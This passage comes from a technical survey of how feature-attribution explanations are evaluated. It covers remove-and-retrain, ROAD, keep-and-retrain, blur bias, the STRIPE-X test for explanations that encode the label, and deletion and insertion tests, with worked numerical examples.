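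These images look natural enough for the original model to classify them without retraining. Rong and colleagues call this combination ROAD, for "remove and debias". The table shows the accuracy on CIFAR-10 after removal of the 50% of pixels that the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients ranked highest:

| Fill | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 14.7% | 75.0% |
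| Noisy linear | 45.6% (ROAD) | 67.5% |

The new fill raises the original model's accuracy, presumably because the images are more like those it was trained on. It lowers the retrained model's accuracy, as expected if the mask is harder to detect. The gap between the models shrinks from 60 percentage points to 22, which is still too large for ROAD's accuracy to measure how much evidence remains in the image.

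The rankings of the eight methods agree much better than the accuracies do. These are the rank correlations between different versions of the test:

| Rankings compared | Average colour | Noisy linear |
|---|---|---|
| Removing vs keeping, retrained model | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Removing vs keeping, original model | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Retrained vs original model, removing | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Retrained vs original model, keeping | 0.09 | 0.94 |

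Rong and colleagues conclude that retraining is no longer necessary. Without it, grading one attribution method took 33 seconds instead of 65 minutes.

The improvement did not fully carry over to Food-101, a collection of larger photographs of dishes. Rankings with and without retraining still agreed well, with a correlation of 0.81 in both directions. But the correlation between the rankings from removing and keeping pixels was −0.03 under ROAD, lower than the 0.32 for the original model with the average colour. Rong and colleagues point out that the methods' curves were very close on this dataset, so small differences could change the order. They also doubt that perfect agreement is desirable, since a method may be better at finding irrelevant pixels than relevant ones. Two tests can also agree because they share a bias, so agreement does not prove that either is accurate.

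ROAD also doesn't fix label leakage. If a method used the true label to keep only the evidence for it, a smooth fill hides the gaps but doesn't restore the opposing evidence. The fill also depends on neighbouring pixels being alike, which has no obvious counterpart in text, where a masked word such as "denies" can't be filled in by averaging the words on either side.

### Why gradient methods did worse than random

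In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) found another way retraining can distort the score, which they call the sign issue. ROAR removes the features with the highest scores first, so features with strongly negative scores remain, and these can be very informative.

Suppose 100 photographs show cats and 100 show dogs, and a striped cushion appears in 30 of the cat photographs and 60 of the dog photographs. The cushion is evidence for a dog, so if each explanation is for the animal shown, it gets a positive score in the dog photographs and a negative one in the cat photographs. ROAR then deletes the cushion from the dog photographs and leaves it in the cat photographs. The new model learns from the altered data that a cushion always means a cat, even though two thirds of the original photographs with a cushion showed dogs.

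Scoring with the original model instead of a retrained one would prevent this. The original model still treats the cushion as evidence for a dog, so its accuracy falls. Making the gaps invisible would not help, because a retrained model could still get the answer from the cushion that remains.

Parts of the object can also get negative scores. A classifier usually converts its raw class scores into probabilities that add up to one. If a patch of fur adds 1 to the raw score for "dog" and 2 to the raw score for "cat", and the two scores were equal before, the probability of "dog" falls from 50% to 27%. The fur then gets a negative score for "dog" even though it raised the raw score for that class.

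Cai and colleagues recommend returning to keep-and-retrain, which tests whether the top-ranked features are useful, not whether the attribution found every useful feature. They also propose two versions that need less computation. One continues training the original model on 20% of the training images. The other adjusts only the model's final layer, using 10% of the images, and they estimate that this can be 100 times faster than full retraining. Adjusting only the final layer also keeps the evaluator closer to the model being explained.

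The choice of test can reverse the ranking. These are the accuracies on MNIST with 90% of the pixels hidden:

| Method | Remove and retrain (lower is better) | Keep and retrain (higher is better) | Keep and adjust final layer (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 78.6% | 78.6% | 32.9% |
| Plain gradients | 88.9% | 94.4% | 59.2% |
| SmoothGrad | 89.3% | 97.3% | 74.2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 97.0% | 99.0% | 96.5% |

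Integrated Gradients goes from last to first. It also came first in keep-and-retrain on two other datasets, though on CIFAR-10 its lead over SmoothGrad was only 0.4 percentage points, less than the variation between training runs.

The results on ImageNet were less uniform. With the final-layer test and 90% of pixels hidden, Integrated Gradients scored 24.7% on a convolutional network, compared with 13.0% for a random ranking. On a Swin transformer, it scored 9.9%, barely above the 8.0% for random. Adding noise along the path over which the method averages gradients raised the Swin score to 42.9%. Cai and colleagues suspect that too much of the straight path lies in regions where the gradients are uninformative, or that contributions from interacting features cancel out along it.

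One reason for caution about their recommendation is that they did not check whether the new models were using the mask itself to predict the class. Keep-and-retrain gives a high score to a mask that reveals the class. L2X could encode the MNIST digits in single pixels, so 99.0% accuracy from a tenth of the pixels is not necessarily due to those pixels' values. Adjusting only the final layer makes such a code harder to learn, but doesn't rule it out.

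Second, Cai and colleagues take the high rank of Integrated Gradients as a sign that their tests work, because theory led them to expect it. They expected it partly because the method compares each input with a baseline, and they fill hidden pixels with that same baseline, so the test may suit this method better than its rivals.

Cai and colleagues also dispute Hooker and colleagues' verdict on keep-and-retrain. They argue that ROAR seemed better at separating methods partly because it penalized only those with signed scores. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad produce no negative scores, so the sign issue doesn't affect them. Hooker and colleagues' results give this argument some support. When they squared the scores of the three gradient methods, all three went from worse than random to slightly better than random. But SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did much better than that, so the sign issue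 can't be the whole explanation.

### Blurred maps score better

The shape of the removed region may explain some of the rest. Hooker and colleagues noticed that the two successful methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, tested the effect of shape alone on photographs of 200 bird species. After they removed a random half of the pixels, a retrained network was 71.0% accurate, compared with 28.2% when they removed a randomly placed rectangle of the same area. With 90% removed, the figures were 62.0% and 5.3%. A rectangle can remove the whole bird, while scattered gaps leave neighbouring pixels that show much the same thing. The rectangle therefore looks far better under ROAR, even though neither ranking contains any information about a model.

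Song and colleagues then blurred real attribution maps before ranking the pixels. Blurring uses only the map, so by the data processing inequality it cannot add information about the model. They made 81 comparisons for each filter, covering three datasets, nine kinds of map and three percentages:

| Filter applied to the map | ROAR score improved | ROAD score improved |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 76 of 81 | 78 of 81 |
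| Maximum of neighbouring scores | 74 of 81 | 76 of 81 |

Some of the improvements were small, so the counts are better evidence of the direction of the bias than of its size. Grad-CAM's results were inconclusive, probably because its maps are already coarse. An early sign of the same bias appeared in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), where smoothing one method's maps brought its ROAR result on CIFAR-10 level with Grad-CAM's.

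ROAD does not correct this, because it fills in the missing pixels without changing which ones are missing. Its fill may add to the problem, since an isolated missing pixel is easier to reconstruct from its neighbours than one in the middle of a large hole.

ROAR remains in wide use. In the 2026 version of their paper, Song and colleagues list applications to images, text, graphs and time series. One is a benchmark that uses ROAR as its main measure on MIMIC-IV, the hospital database used for the readmission task. ROAD is part of Quantus, a software toolkit for evaluating explanations. Song and colleagues would keep both tests, but they advise against ranking methods by ROAR alone and recommend reporting how smooth each method's maps are. Their experiments cover only images, and the bias may differ in text, which has no direct equivalent of a blurred map.

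Anyone who retrains the model can also train a classifier on the masks alone, a check from Rong and colleagues. If that classifier's accuracy is far above chance, the retrained model could be predicting labels from the masks too.

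## Can a score detect that an explanation encodes the label?

Training a classifier on the masks alone, as Rong and colleagues suggest, does not detect every kind of encoding. In the earlier example with three bits, the label usually equals a when c is 1 and b when c is 0. The explanation shows the relevant bit but never c, so the mask reveals c. But c alone does not help predict the label, so a classifier that received only the masks would be right half of the time, and the test would miss the encoding. The mask helps predict the label only in combination with the value shown.

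### Weak and strong detection

Puli and colleagues define two standards for scores meant to detect encoding. A score weakly detects encoding if every explanation that achieves the best possible score is non-encoding. It strongly detects encoding if every non-encoding explanation scores higher than every encoding one. A score that fails the weak standard also fails the strong one, because at least one encoding explanation achieves the best possible score and no non-encoding explanation can score higher.

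ROAR and FRESH both fail the weak standard. ROAR hides the selected features and retrains a model on the rest. FRESH, a test from 2020, deletes the selected features instead of masking them, as Puli and colleagues describe it. Both tests give their best score when the remaining features predict the label no better than guessing. In the three-bit example, the explanation selects a when c is 1, so the tests remove a and leave b and c. The label does not depend on b in these cases, so the retrained model can only guess. The same happens when c is 0. The encoding explanation therefore gets the best possible score from both tests. Deleting the features instead of masking them makes no difference, because c remains in the input either way.

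Keep-and-retrain also fails, because the retrained model can learn the code and predict the label as well from one bit as from all three.

### Why the random-mask evaluator passes only the weak standard

The random-mask evaluator can't learn this code. Given a = 1, it assigns y = 1 the 70% that the value alone supports, not the 90% that holds when the explanation shows a = 1. Its average log-likelihood is

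0.9 × ln 0.7 + 0.1 × ln 0.3 = −0.441,

compared with 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.325 for the full input. The encoding explanation loses 0.116 nats because the evaluator is less confident than it could be.

Puli and colleagues prove that an encoding explanation always scores lower than the full input if the evaluator is optimal. The gap is the same average KL divergence that the best attribution minimizes. It is zero only if the shown values support the same prediction as the full input. In that case the explanation does not encode, because the method selected the values by looking at the full input, so the selection can't add any information beyond the values themselves.

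The proof covers only explanations that reach the best possible score. People usually want short explanations, and a short one may not be able to reach it:

| Features shown | Encodes? | Average log-likelihood | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | No | −0.325 | 90% |
| c and the bit that counts | No | −0.325 | 90% |
| Only the bit that counts | Yes | −0.441 | 90% |
| Always a and b | No | −0.509 | 70% |
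| Always a | No | −0.611 | 70% |
| Always c | No | −0.693 | 50% |

With one feature allowed, the encoding explanation scores higher than both non-encoding choices, a and c, and even higher than a non-encoding explanation that shows both a and b. Puli and colleagues prove that no other single-feature explanation scores higher, so maximizing the evaluator's score under a one-feature limit may well produce an explanation that encodes the label.

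The inclusion AUC has the same problem because it includes the scores of explanations too small to match the full input. A ranking that puts the bit that counts first and c second scores −0.441, −0.325 and −0.325 at the three sizes, for an inclusion AUC of −0.364. No ranking can score higher, even though the top feature of this one encodes the label. A ranking with c first and the bit that counts second never encodes the label, but its inclusion AUC is lower, at −0.448.

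The last column of the table shows that if the score were accuracy, the encoding explanation would tie with the full input at 90%, and the evaluator would fail even the weak standard. The ROC AUC would also be 0.9 for both, because the evaluator orders the cases the same way and differs only in its confidence. In simulations, Puli and colleagues found several encoding explanations that matched the best possible accuracy and ROC AUC. The weak guarantee therefore applies to the log-likelihood version of the inclusion AUC but not to the accuracy version in *FastSHAP*.

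*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023), by Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, shows how easily someone could exploit this. For each movie review, they used only a model's prediction, and selected words more typical of the predicted class than of the other. With just ten tokens per review, the evaluator reached 83.7% accuracy, which was above their cut-off, so they would not have classed the explanations as encoding. Someone with direct access to the evaluator could go further and look for a single token that makes it predict the desired label.

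### Subtracting a penalty for encoding

To achieve strong detection, Puli and colleagues subtract a penalty from the evaluator's log-likelihood. They call the result STRIPE-X, short for "strongly information-penalized evaluator", and the penalty term ENCODE-METER:

STRIPE-X = E[ log q( y | xᵥ ) ] − α × ENCODE-METER

ENCODE-METER = E[ I( Eᵥ ; y | xᵥ = a ) ]

The symbols v, xᵥ and Eᵥ (the indicator of the selection) are those from the definition of encoding. I is mutual information, and the averages are over the explanations the method produces. ENCODE-METER measures how much information the selection adds about the label once we know the shown values. It is zero exactly when the explanation does not encode. The constant α sets the weight of the penalty.

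In the three-bit example, suppose we know only that a = 1. The label is then 1 with probability 70%, which leaves an uncertainty of 0.611 nats. Learning whether the method selected a amounts to learning c. If it did, the probability is 90% and the uncertainty falls to 0.325. If it did not, the probability is 50% and the uncertainty rises to 0.693. The average is 0.509, so the selection adds

0.611 − 0.509 = 0.102 nats.

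The other possible explanations give the same figure by symmetry. With α = 20, STRIPE-X is −0.441 − 20 × 0.102 ≈ −2.48, and the encoding explanation drops from third place in the table to last.

A non-encoding explanation can't score below −H(y), where H(y) is the entropy of the label. For such an explanation, the evaluator's probabilities are the true ones given everything the explanation reveals, and on average accurate evidence can't make predictions worse than using the label frequencies alone, which scores −H(y). For two equally common classes, this floor is −0.693. The encoding explanation scores below the floor, and so below every non-encoding explanation, once 0.102 × α exceeds 0.693 − 0.441, which here means any α above about 2.5.

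The floor also works as a warning threshold when only one explanation method is being scored. If STRIPE-X is below −H(y) and the estimates are accurate, the explanation encodes. For the ECG data, the threshold would be about −0.27. This threshold complements the full-input line on an inclusion curve, which is a ceiling for methods that don't use the true label.

A score above the threshold is less informative. Puli and colleagues prove that for any encoding explanation and any non-encoding one, a large enough α ranks them correctly. The required α depends on the explanation, and the proof does not give one value that works for all of them.

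### Estimating the penalty

The first term of STRIPE-X needs only a random-mask evaluator or a generative model that fills in the hidden features. For the second term, Puli and colleagues train a classifier to predict which features the method selected. The classifier receives the values of a set of features, along with either the true label or a blank. If the label helps it predict the selection, the selection carries information about the label.

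For a = 1 in the three-bit example, a perfect classifier without the label would give a 50% chance that the method selected a. With the label, it would give 64% if y is 1 and 17% if y is 0. The KL divergences between these predictions and the 50% are 0.041 and 0.243 nats. The evaluator's probabilities for the two labels, 70% and 30%, supply the weights:

0.7 × 0.041 + 0.3 × 0.243 = 0.102 nats, as before.

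Each explanation method needs a new classifier, but Puli and colleagues also describe an alternative that avoids this. It draws a label from the evaluator's prediction, uses a generative model to complete the input so that it fits the shown values and that label, and runs the explanation method on the result. It repeats this many times and computes the estimate from how often the method makes the same selection under each label. This requires a good generative model and many runs of the explanation method, so it would be impractical for a method as slow as SHAP-KL.

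STRIPE-X grades explanations of the data when the labels come from the data. To grade explanations of a model, Puli and colleagues would instead draw the labels from that model's predicted probabilities.

### Tests on simulated data and pictures

Puli and colleagues first tried the scores on simulated inputs with five features, the three from the example and two that are noise. Every feature was a bit in one version, and all but the control flow feature were continuous in the other. They built one explanation of each encoding type and compared them with a non-encoding explanation that always showed the first feature.

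The results matched the calculations. The evaluator scored the marginal encoding explanation at about −0.4 and the non-encoding one at about −0.6. ROAR did not distinguish the marginal encoding explanation from one that showed the entire input. With α = 20, STRIPE-X scored all three encoding explanations below the −0.69 threshold and the non-encoding one above it.

The second test used the four-patch images from the earlier REAL-X experiment, in which the colour on the left determines whether the upper or the lower picture of a cat or dog supplies the label. These are the scores on 10,000 test images (higher is better for all three):

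| Explanation | Encodes? | ROAR | Random-mask evaluator | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and the picture that counts | No | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the lower picture | No | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Upper or lower colour patch, as a code for the label | Yes (position) | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| The patch that best supports the full-input prediction | Yes (prediction) | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
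| Only the picture that counts | Yes (marginal) | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

ROAR gave two of the encoding explanations the same score as the best one. The evaluator ranked the best explanation first but ranked those two above the non-encoding one that always shows the lower picture. STRIPE-X ranked the explanations correctly.

It did so by a smaller margin than the theory predicts. The colour and the pictures determine the label completely, so we can calculate ENCODE-METER exactly for the marginal explanation, assuming that the colours and animals are each equally common and every animal is recognizable. A dog in one picture makes "dog" 75% likely, and learning that this picture counts makes it certain, so the selection adds 0.216 nats. The published scores imply an estimate of only (0.87 − 0.41) / 20 = 0.023, about a ninth of that. With α = 10 the score would have been −0.64, which is above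 the warning threshold, so the test would not have raised a warning. For the position code, the exact value is 0.693 and the implied estimate is 0.263.

Puli and colleagues chose α = 20 because, at that value, explanations known to be encoding scored below those known not to be. The large value partly made up for a classifier that missed most of the encoding. Someone with a new dataset usually has no such known cases to use in choosing α.

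REAL-X, which left out the control flow feature when it could select only one feature or patch, also fell below the threshold in both tests. In the simulations, Puli and colleagues searched directly for the selections with the highest evaluator score instead of training a neural network for REAL-X, so poor training can't be the cause there. REAL-X maximizes the evaluator's score, and when it can select only one feature, the highest-scoring explanation encodes the label.

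### Words selected by Llama 3

The earlier experiment with Llama 3 is the only one in which Puli and colleagues did not design the explanation method themselves or take it from research on the problem. They estimated both parts of STRIPE-X with fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, a smaller language model:

−0.497 − 20 × 0.114 ≈ −2.78

This is far below the threshold of −0.69, and here any α above about 1.7 would have given the same result.

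Puli and colleagues then examined the explanations to find out why. As described earlier, Llama 3 usually left out the closing sentence, which determines whether the adjectives trade places. When a review described a resplendent day and a hollow movie, Llama 3 listed only "hollow" if the review ended normally and only "resplendent" if the ending swapped the adjectives. The reasoning in both of the prompt's worked examples referred to that closing sentence.

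Training a smaller model on a large model's explanations is an established technique. If the explanations have such omissions, the smaller model might learn to ignore the words that indicate which adjective to use.

However, the evidence comes from only one model, one prompt and one sentence pattern. To estimate ENCODE-METER, Puli and colleagues kept only the reviews with the five most common selections, which left 8,136 of the 10,000.

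An explanation with a low STRIPE-X score can still correctly report where a model directs its attention. Puli and colleagues construct a small attention-based model in which a control flow feature determines which of two other features receives the attention. The model predicts the label as well as possible. An explanation that reports the feature with the most attention correctly names one of the two, but it encodes the label because it omits the control flow feature.

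### Estimation errors and rare selections

All of these guarantees assume an accurate evaluator. Puli and colleagues show how an inaccurate one can reward leakage. In their example, the label is 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match, and two other features are noise. Suppose the evaluator wrongly predicts 1 with certainty when it sees only the first noise feature, and 0 when it sees only the second. A method that computes the label, then shows the first noise feature for 1 and the second for 0, gets a perfect score of 0. With an accurate evaluator, it would score −0.693. Puli and colleagues consider the retinal images in *Don't be fooled* a real example of misestimation, since small subsets of those images scored higher than the full input.

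STRIPE-X gives some protection here, because the classifier behind ENCODE-METER learns from the true labels. In this example, the selection reveals the label completely, so ENCODE-METER would be 0.693 nats, and with α = 20 the score would fall to about −13.9. But α also multiplies the classifier's errors. The explanation that always showed the lower picture doesn't encode the label, yet its score was only 0.08 above the threshold. STRIPE-X would have flagged it if ENCODE-METER had been just 0.004 nats too high.

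Raising α makes these false alarms more likely, while lowering it lets more encoding through. Choosing α would be difficult even with a perfect estimate of ENCODE-METER, because the penalty shrinks when each selection is rare. Suppose the three-bit input also contains 50 irrelevant features, and the method shows one of them, picked at random, next to the bit that matters. The method still hides c, and the evaluator's score is still −0.441. But given the values shown, the chance that the method would make exactly this selection falls from one in two to one in a hundred. Such a rare event carries little information on average, so ENCODE-METER drops from 0.102 to about 0.0012 nats. With α = 20, STRIPE-X is −0.465, which is well above the threshold and above the score of the non-encoding explanation that always shows a. An α of about 215 would be needed to bring it below the threshold.

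For the discharge notes, there are more than 10¹⁷ ways to keep 13 tokens out of 128, so almost every note would have its own selection, and a classifier would have no repeated selections to learn from. Each published experiment had at most a handful of possible selections. For long texts, it may be more realistic to define features coarsely, for example as whole sections of a note.

Strong detection may also be stricter than users want. It requires ranking an explanation that always shows the patient's hair colour above one that picks the right scan for every patient but leaves out the troponin result. The hair-colour explanation doesn't encode the label, but it is useless, while the other is useful despite being incomplete. Reporting the evaluator's score and ENCODE-METER separately would let readers decide how to weigh them, so nobody would have to choose α.

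The definition of encoding also assumes that the explanation method sees only the input. Puli and colleagues leave for future work an extension to methods that use the true label, which would cover label leakage.

No other group appears to have published a replication of STRIPE-X. The closest independent evidence is a count by Ellinson and colleagues, in which REAL-X's explanations always included the control flow feature. This fits the theory, because REAL-X can reach the best evaluator score when explanation size is not limited, and an explanation with that score does not encode the label. This kind of count requires no evaluator and no α, but it works only when someone already knows which feature controls the others.

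## What do deletion and insertion tests measure, and which leaks do they catch?

Most of the scores so far require training an extra model, but deletion and insertion tests query the original model. Both change the input step by step, following an attribution's ranking of the features, and track the model's probability for one class. The insertion test checks whether the top-ranked features are enough to produce the prediction, and the deletion test checks whether they are necessary for it.

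Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, defined both tests for image classifiers. The deletion test works as follows:

1. Give the model the full image and record its probability for the class it considers most likely.
2. Set the highest-scoring group of pixels to zero and record the probability of the same class again.
3. Continue down the ranking until every pixel is zero.
4. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed, and take the area under the curve. A lower area is better.

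The insertion test runs the other way:

1. Start with a blurred copy of the image and record the probability of the class.
2. Restore the highest-scoring group of pixels to their original values and record it again.
3. Continue until the whole image is back.
4. Take the area under this curve. A higher area is better.

The insertion test starts from a blurred image because sharp-edged patches on a plain background can look like an object, such as a balloon. The area under each test's curve lies between 0 and 1 and equals the average probability along the curve. In *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) interpret a deletion score of 0.27 for a photograph of an albatross as meaning that the classifier stops recognizing the bird after about 27% of the pixels are removed. This is exact only if the probability stays at 1 until that point and then drops immediately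 to 0.

Petsiuk and colleagues wanted to test attributions without relying on human judgement. If an attribution is scored against a box that a person drew around a car, for example, it loses points for highlighting the road, even when the classifier also relies on the road.

The RISE paper used the deletion and insertion tests to compare its RISE method with three others on ImageNet photographs. The method hides random parts of an image many times and gives a pixel a high score if the class probability tends to be high when that pixel is visible.

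| Method | Deletion, ResNet50 | Insertion, ResNet50 | Deletion, VGG16 | Insertion, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| Sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |

RISE came first on both tests and both networks. All four methods have better deletion scores on VGG16, so Petsiuk and colleagues' claim that the scores are better for ResNet50, the more accurate network, is true only of insertion. This would happen if VGG16 generally gave lower probabilities, which reduce both areas whatever the attribution. The scores are therefore useful for comparing methods on one model, but not for comparing models.

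### Earlier and later versions

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) described a predecessor of the deletion test in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*. They replaced regions of 9 × 9 pixels with random noise, starting with the most relevant region, and stopped after 100 regions, or 15.7% of the image. Their score is the average fall in the classifier's output for the predicted class, so a higher score is better.

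If the test stops early, the score depends mainly on the features with the highest attributions. Petsiuk and colleagues run the process to the end, so the order of the least important pixels also affects the score.

The versions of these tests for text are sufficiency and comprehensiveness, two of the three faithfulness tests in the first section. DeYoung and colleagues proposed them in *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for models that quote parts of a text as reasons for their predictions. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a low value means the selected words suffice.

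Sufficiency and comprehensiveness each correspond to one point on a curve, provided that all the tests treat missing words the same way. Sufficiency is the full prediction minus the value of the insertion curve at the chosen number of words, and comprehensiveness is the full prediction minus the value of the deletion curve at that number. Someone who plans to show a doctor ten words can use these two numbers and ignore the rest of the ranking.

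### How they differ from the inclusion AUC

The insertion test and the inclusion AUC both add features in order of importance. But the inclusion AUC measures how well a separate evaluator predicts the true label, while the insertion test measures how strongly the original model favours one class. The insertion test needs no labels if that class is the model's own prediction.

Querying the original model matters when two features carry the same information. In the earlier example, the inclusion AUC could not show whether the model used the word "furosemide" or the diagnosis of heart failure. The deletion test can, because removing "furosemide" does not change the prediction and removing the diagnosis does. An attribution that ranks the drug first therefore gets a worse score.

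The disadvantage is that these tests bring back the problem of unfamiliar inputs, which random-mask evaluators are meant to solve.

The insertion test may also suit explanations of a fixed class, for which Jethani and colleagues left the choice of evaluation open. In their example, a chemist looks for the parts of a molecule that are most promising for stopping bacterial growth. The inclusion AUC can penalize an explanation that shows those parts, whereas an insertion test that tracks the predicted probability of stopping growth rewards it.

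### What the area rewards

Hama and colleagues worked out which orderings produce a large area. They replace the features of one input with those of another, one at a time, and add up the model's outputs along the way. With n features, the total is

AUC = Σ (n − last(u) + 1) × Δ(u),

where the sum runs over all groups u of features. Δ(u) is the effect that the group has jointly, beyond the effects of its smaller subgroups, and last(u) is the position in the ranking of the group's last member. For a single feature, Δ is simply the change it causes alone. The empty group stands for the output before any replacement, and its position is 0.

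An effect counts toward the score from the step where it appears until the end of the curve, so a feature that raises the output adds more if it comes early. If a combination of features raises the output only when complete, its effect starts when the last member is added, so ranking all the members near the top gives a higher score. If two features partly repeat each other, their joint effect is negative, and ranking one of them late gives a higher score.

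Because of this, ranking features by Shapley value does not always give the largest insertion area. Hama and colleagues prove this with three features that raise the output by 3, 2 and 1 on their own. If the first two overlap, so that together they add 3.5 instead of 5, the three Shapley values are 2.25, 1.25 and 1.

| Order | Outputs along the curve | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| By Shapley value: first, second, third | 0, 3, 3.5, 4.5 | 11 |
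| First, third, second | 0, 3, 4, 4.5 | 11.5 |

The second feature mostly repeats the first, so it should come later in the order. SHAP-KL ranked the two mentions of heart failure badly for a similar reason. Hama and colleagues show that the Shapley order is always best for some common models, including logistic regression.

The formula also gives the expected score of a random order. If the features do not interact, this is the area under a straight line between the first and last outputs. Interactions change the expected score because each takes effect only when the last of its features appears, which tends to be late. In a long random order, the second member of a pair appears on average about two thirds of the way through, and the last of three features about three quarters of the way. The expected score is therefore lower than the straight-line area when pairs of features raise the output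 only together, and higher when features repeat each other.

When a model predicts a quantity such as a house price, neither end of the curve is likely to be near zero, so Hama and colleagues prefer to measure the area between the curve and the straight line. On two tabular datasets, one of house prices and one from particle physics, they found that Kernel SHAP did best overall and that Integrated Gradients came close and was much faster.

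### Label leakage depends on the class scored

Querying the original model does not prevent label leakage, even though the model never sees the label of a test case. The earlier counterexample with two features shows this. Label 1 has a probability of (x₁ + x₂)/2, x₂ is always 0.5, and the leaky method hides x₁ whenever x₁ is evidence against the true label.

Take a case with x₁ = 0.2 and true label 1. The model gives label 1 a probability of 0.35, so it predicts class 0. The leaky method ranks the uninformative x₂ first. Suppose that both tests replace a removed feature with 0.5, which is the average of x₁. If the tests track the probability of the true label, inserting x₂ first gives outputs of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.35, and the area is

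0.5 × (0.5 + 0.5)/2 + 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.35)/2 = 0.4625.

The other scores follow in the same way. These figures are calculated for this example and do not come from a published test:

| Class scored | Feature ranked first | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True label (1) | x₂ | 0.4625 | 0.3875 |
| True label (1) | x₁ | 0.3875 | 0.4625 |
| Predicted class (0) | x₂ | 0.5375 | 0.6125 |
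| Predicted class (0) | x₁ | 0.6125 | 0.5375 |

If the tests score the true label, the leaky ranking wins both of them. If they score the predicted class, it loses both.

Averaged over every value of x₁ and both labels, the leaky rule still gets a higher insertion score for the true label than always ranking x₁ first does (0.552 against 0.531). For the predicted class, it gets a lower score (0.573 against 0.594). Model error doesn't explain the leaky rule's advantage on the true label, because in this example the model outputs the correct probabilities even when a feature is missing.

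The protection therefore comes from which class is scored. Petsiuk and colleagues scored the predicted class on ImageNet, as Samek and colleagues did in their experiments, so the true label could not help an attribution in either study. Scoring one fixed class for every case is also safe. Scoring the true label removes this protection, even if the model is the same.

### One-sided explanations still win

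Scoring the predicted class does not solve the problem of overconfidence. The earlier patient with a 52% risk of death had two findings that raised the odds, by factors of 3 and 2, and two that lowered them, by factors of 2.4 and 2.3. Suppose a finding no longer affects the odds once it is removed, so the risk with no findings is 50%.

A one-sided ranking puts both findings that point to death first. A balanced ranking alternates, starting with the factor of 3 and then the factor of 2.4. The scores, again calculated for this example, are:

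| Ranking | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| Balanced | 0.63 | 0.39 |

The one-sided ranking scores best on both tests, even though its top two findings make the risk look like 86%. So neither test catches this kind of prediction-based encoding.

The insertion curve shows the exaggeration. It climbs to 86%, then falls to 52% as the remaining findings return. But the peak raises the attribution's score. One remedy is to measure how far each prediction is from the one given the full input, so that overshooting counts as an error. The average distance along the insertion curve is then 0.19 for the one-sided ranking and 0.12 for the balanced one, so the balanced ranking now scores better.

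### Deletion exposes some codes but not others

The position-based code shows height for pneumonia and hair colour for a cold. Removing the patient's height leaves the original model's prediction unchanged, so the explanation's comprehensiveness is zero. Inserting the height does not change the prediction either. Both tests therefore expose the code, provided they use the original model and not a predictor trained alongside the selector, like the one in L2X.

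The area can still hide the problem. Suppose the record has 50 features and the model relies only on fever, giving pneumonia 90% with the fever reading and 50% without it. A ranking with fever first gets a deletion score of 0.504, and one with height first and fever second gets 0.512. The scores are close because removing height first delays the drop by only a fiftieth of the horizontal axis. The first step of the curve shows the difference far more clearly, because the probability falls by 40 percentage points when fever is removed first and not at all when height is.

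Marginal encoding is harder to detect because the features shown do matter. In the three-bit example, the label usually equals a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, and the explanation shows the relevant bit but not c. Suppose the tests replace each missing bit with a fair coin flip and average the model's predictions. When c is 1, removing a lowers the probability of the predicted class from 0.9 to 0.5. No other single bit causes a larger fall, so the explanation passes the deletion test even though it omits c.

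Removing c has a smaller effect on average. If a and b differ, the probability falls to 0.5, because the model no longer knows which bit to follow. If they agree, it stays at 0.9, since both bits give the same answer. The complete scores, averaged over all inputs and calculated here from the definition of the example, favour the ranking whose top feature encodes:

| Ranking | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
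|---|---|---|
| Relevant bit, c, other bit | 0.767 | 0.567 |
| c, relevant bit, other bit | 0.700 | 0.633 |
| Random order | 0.656 | 0.656 |

Sufficiency is a little more informative than comprehensiveness here, because it reveals that the one-bit explanation is incomplete. Given only a = 1, the model predicts 0.7 instead of 0.9, and adding c restores the 0.9. Comprehensiveness doesn't reveal this, because removing both a and c lowers the probability by 0.4 on average, the same as removing a alone. But if users can see only one bit, sufficiency also scores the relevant bit higher than c, as the random-mask evaluator does.

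### Comparing with a random order

A raw score is hard to interpret without knowing what a random ranking would get. In Li and Ting's *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025), SHAP had a deletion score of about 0.39 on both a set of gene measurements and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images. A random ranking scored 0.47 on the genes and 0.31 on the clothes, so the same SHAP score was better than random on one dataset and worse on the other.

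The averages over all ten datasets also differ between the two tests:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| DFAX | 0.324 | 0.771 |
| SHAP | 0.525 | 0.546 |
| MAPLE | 0.567 | 0.580 |
| Random order | 0.571 | 0.584 |

SHAP did better than random on deletion and worse on insertion. MAPLE, which fits a simple model to similar cases in the dataset, did about as well as random on both. Li and Ting count the insertion results as failures of a basic check. The results are specific to the version of SHAP they used and to their replacement values, which were random draws from a bell curve.

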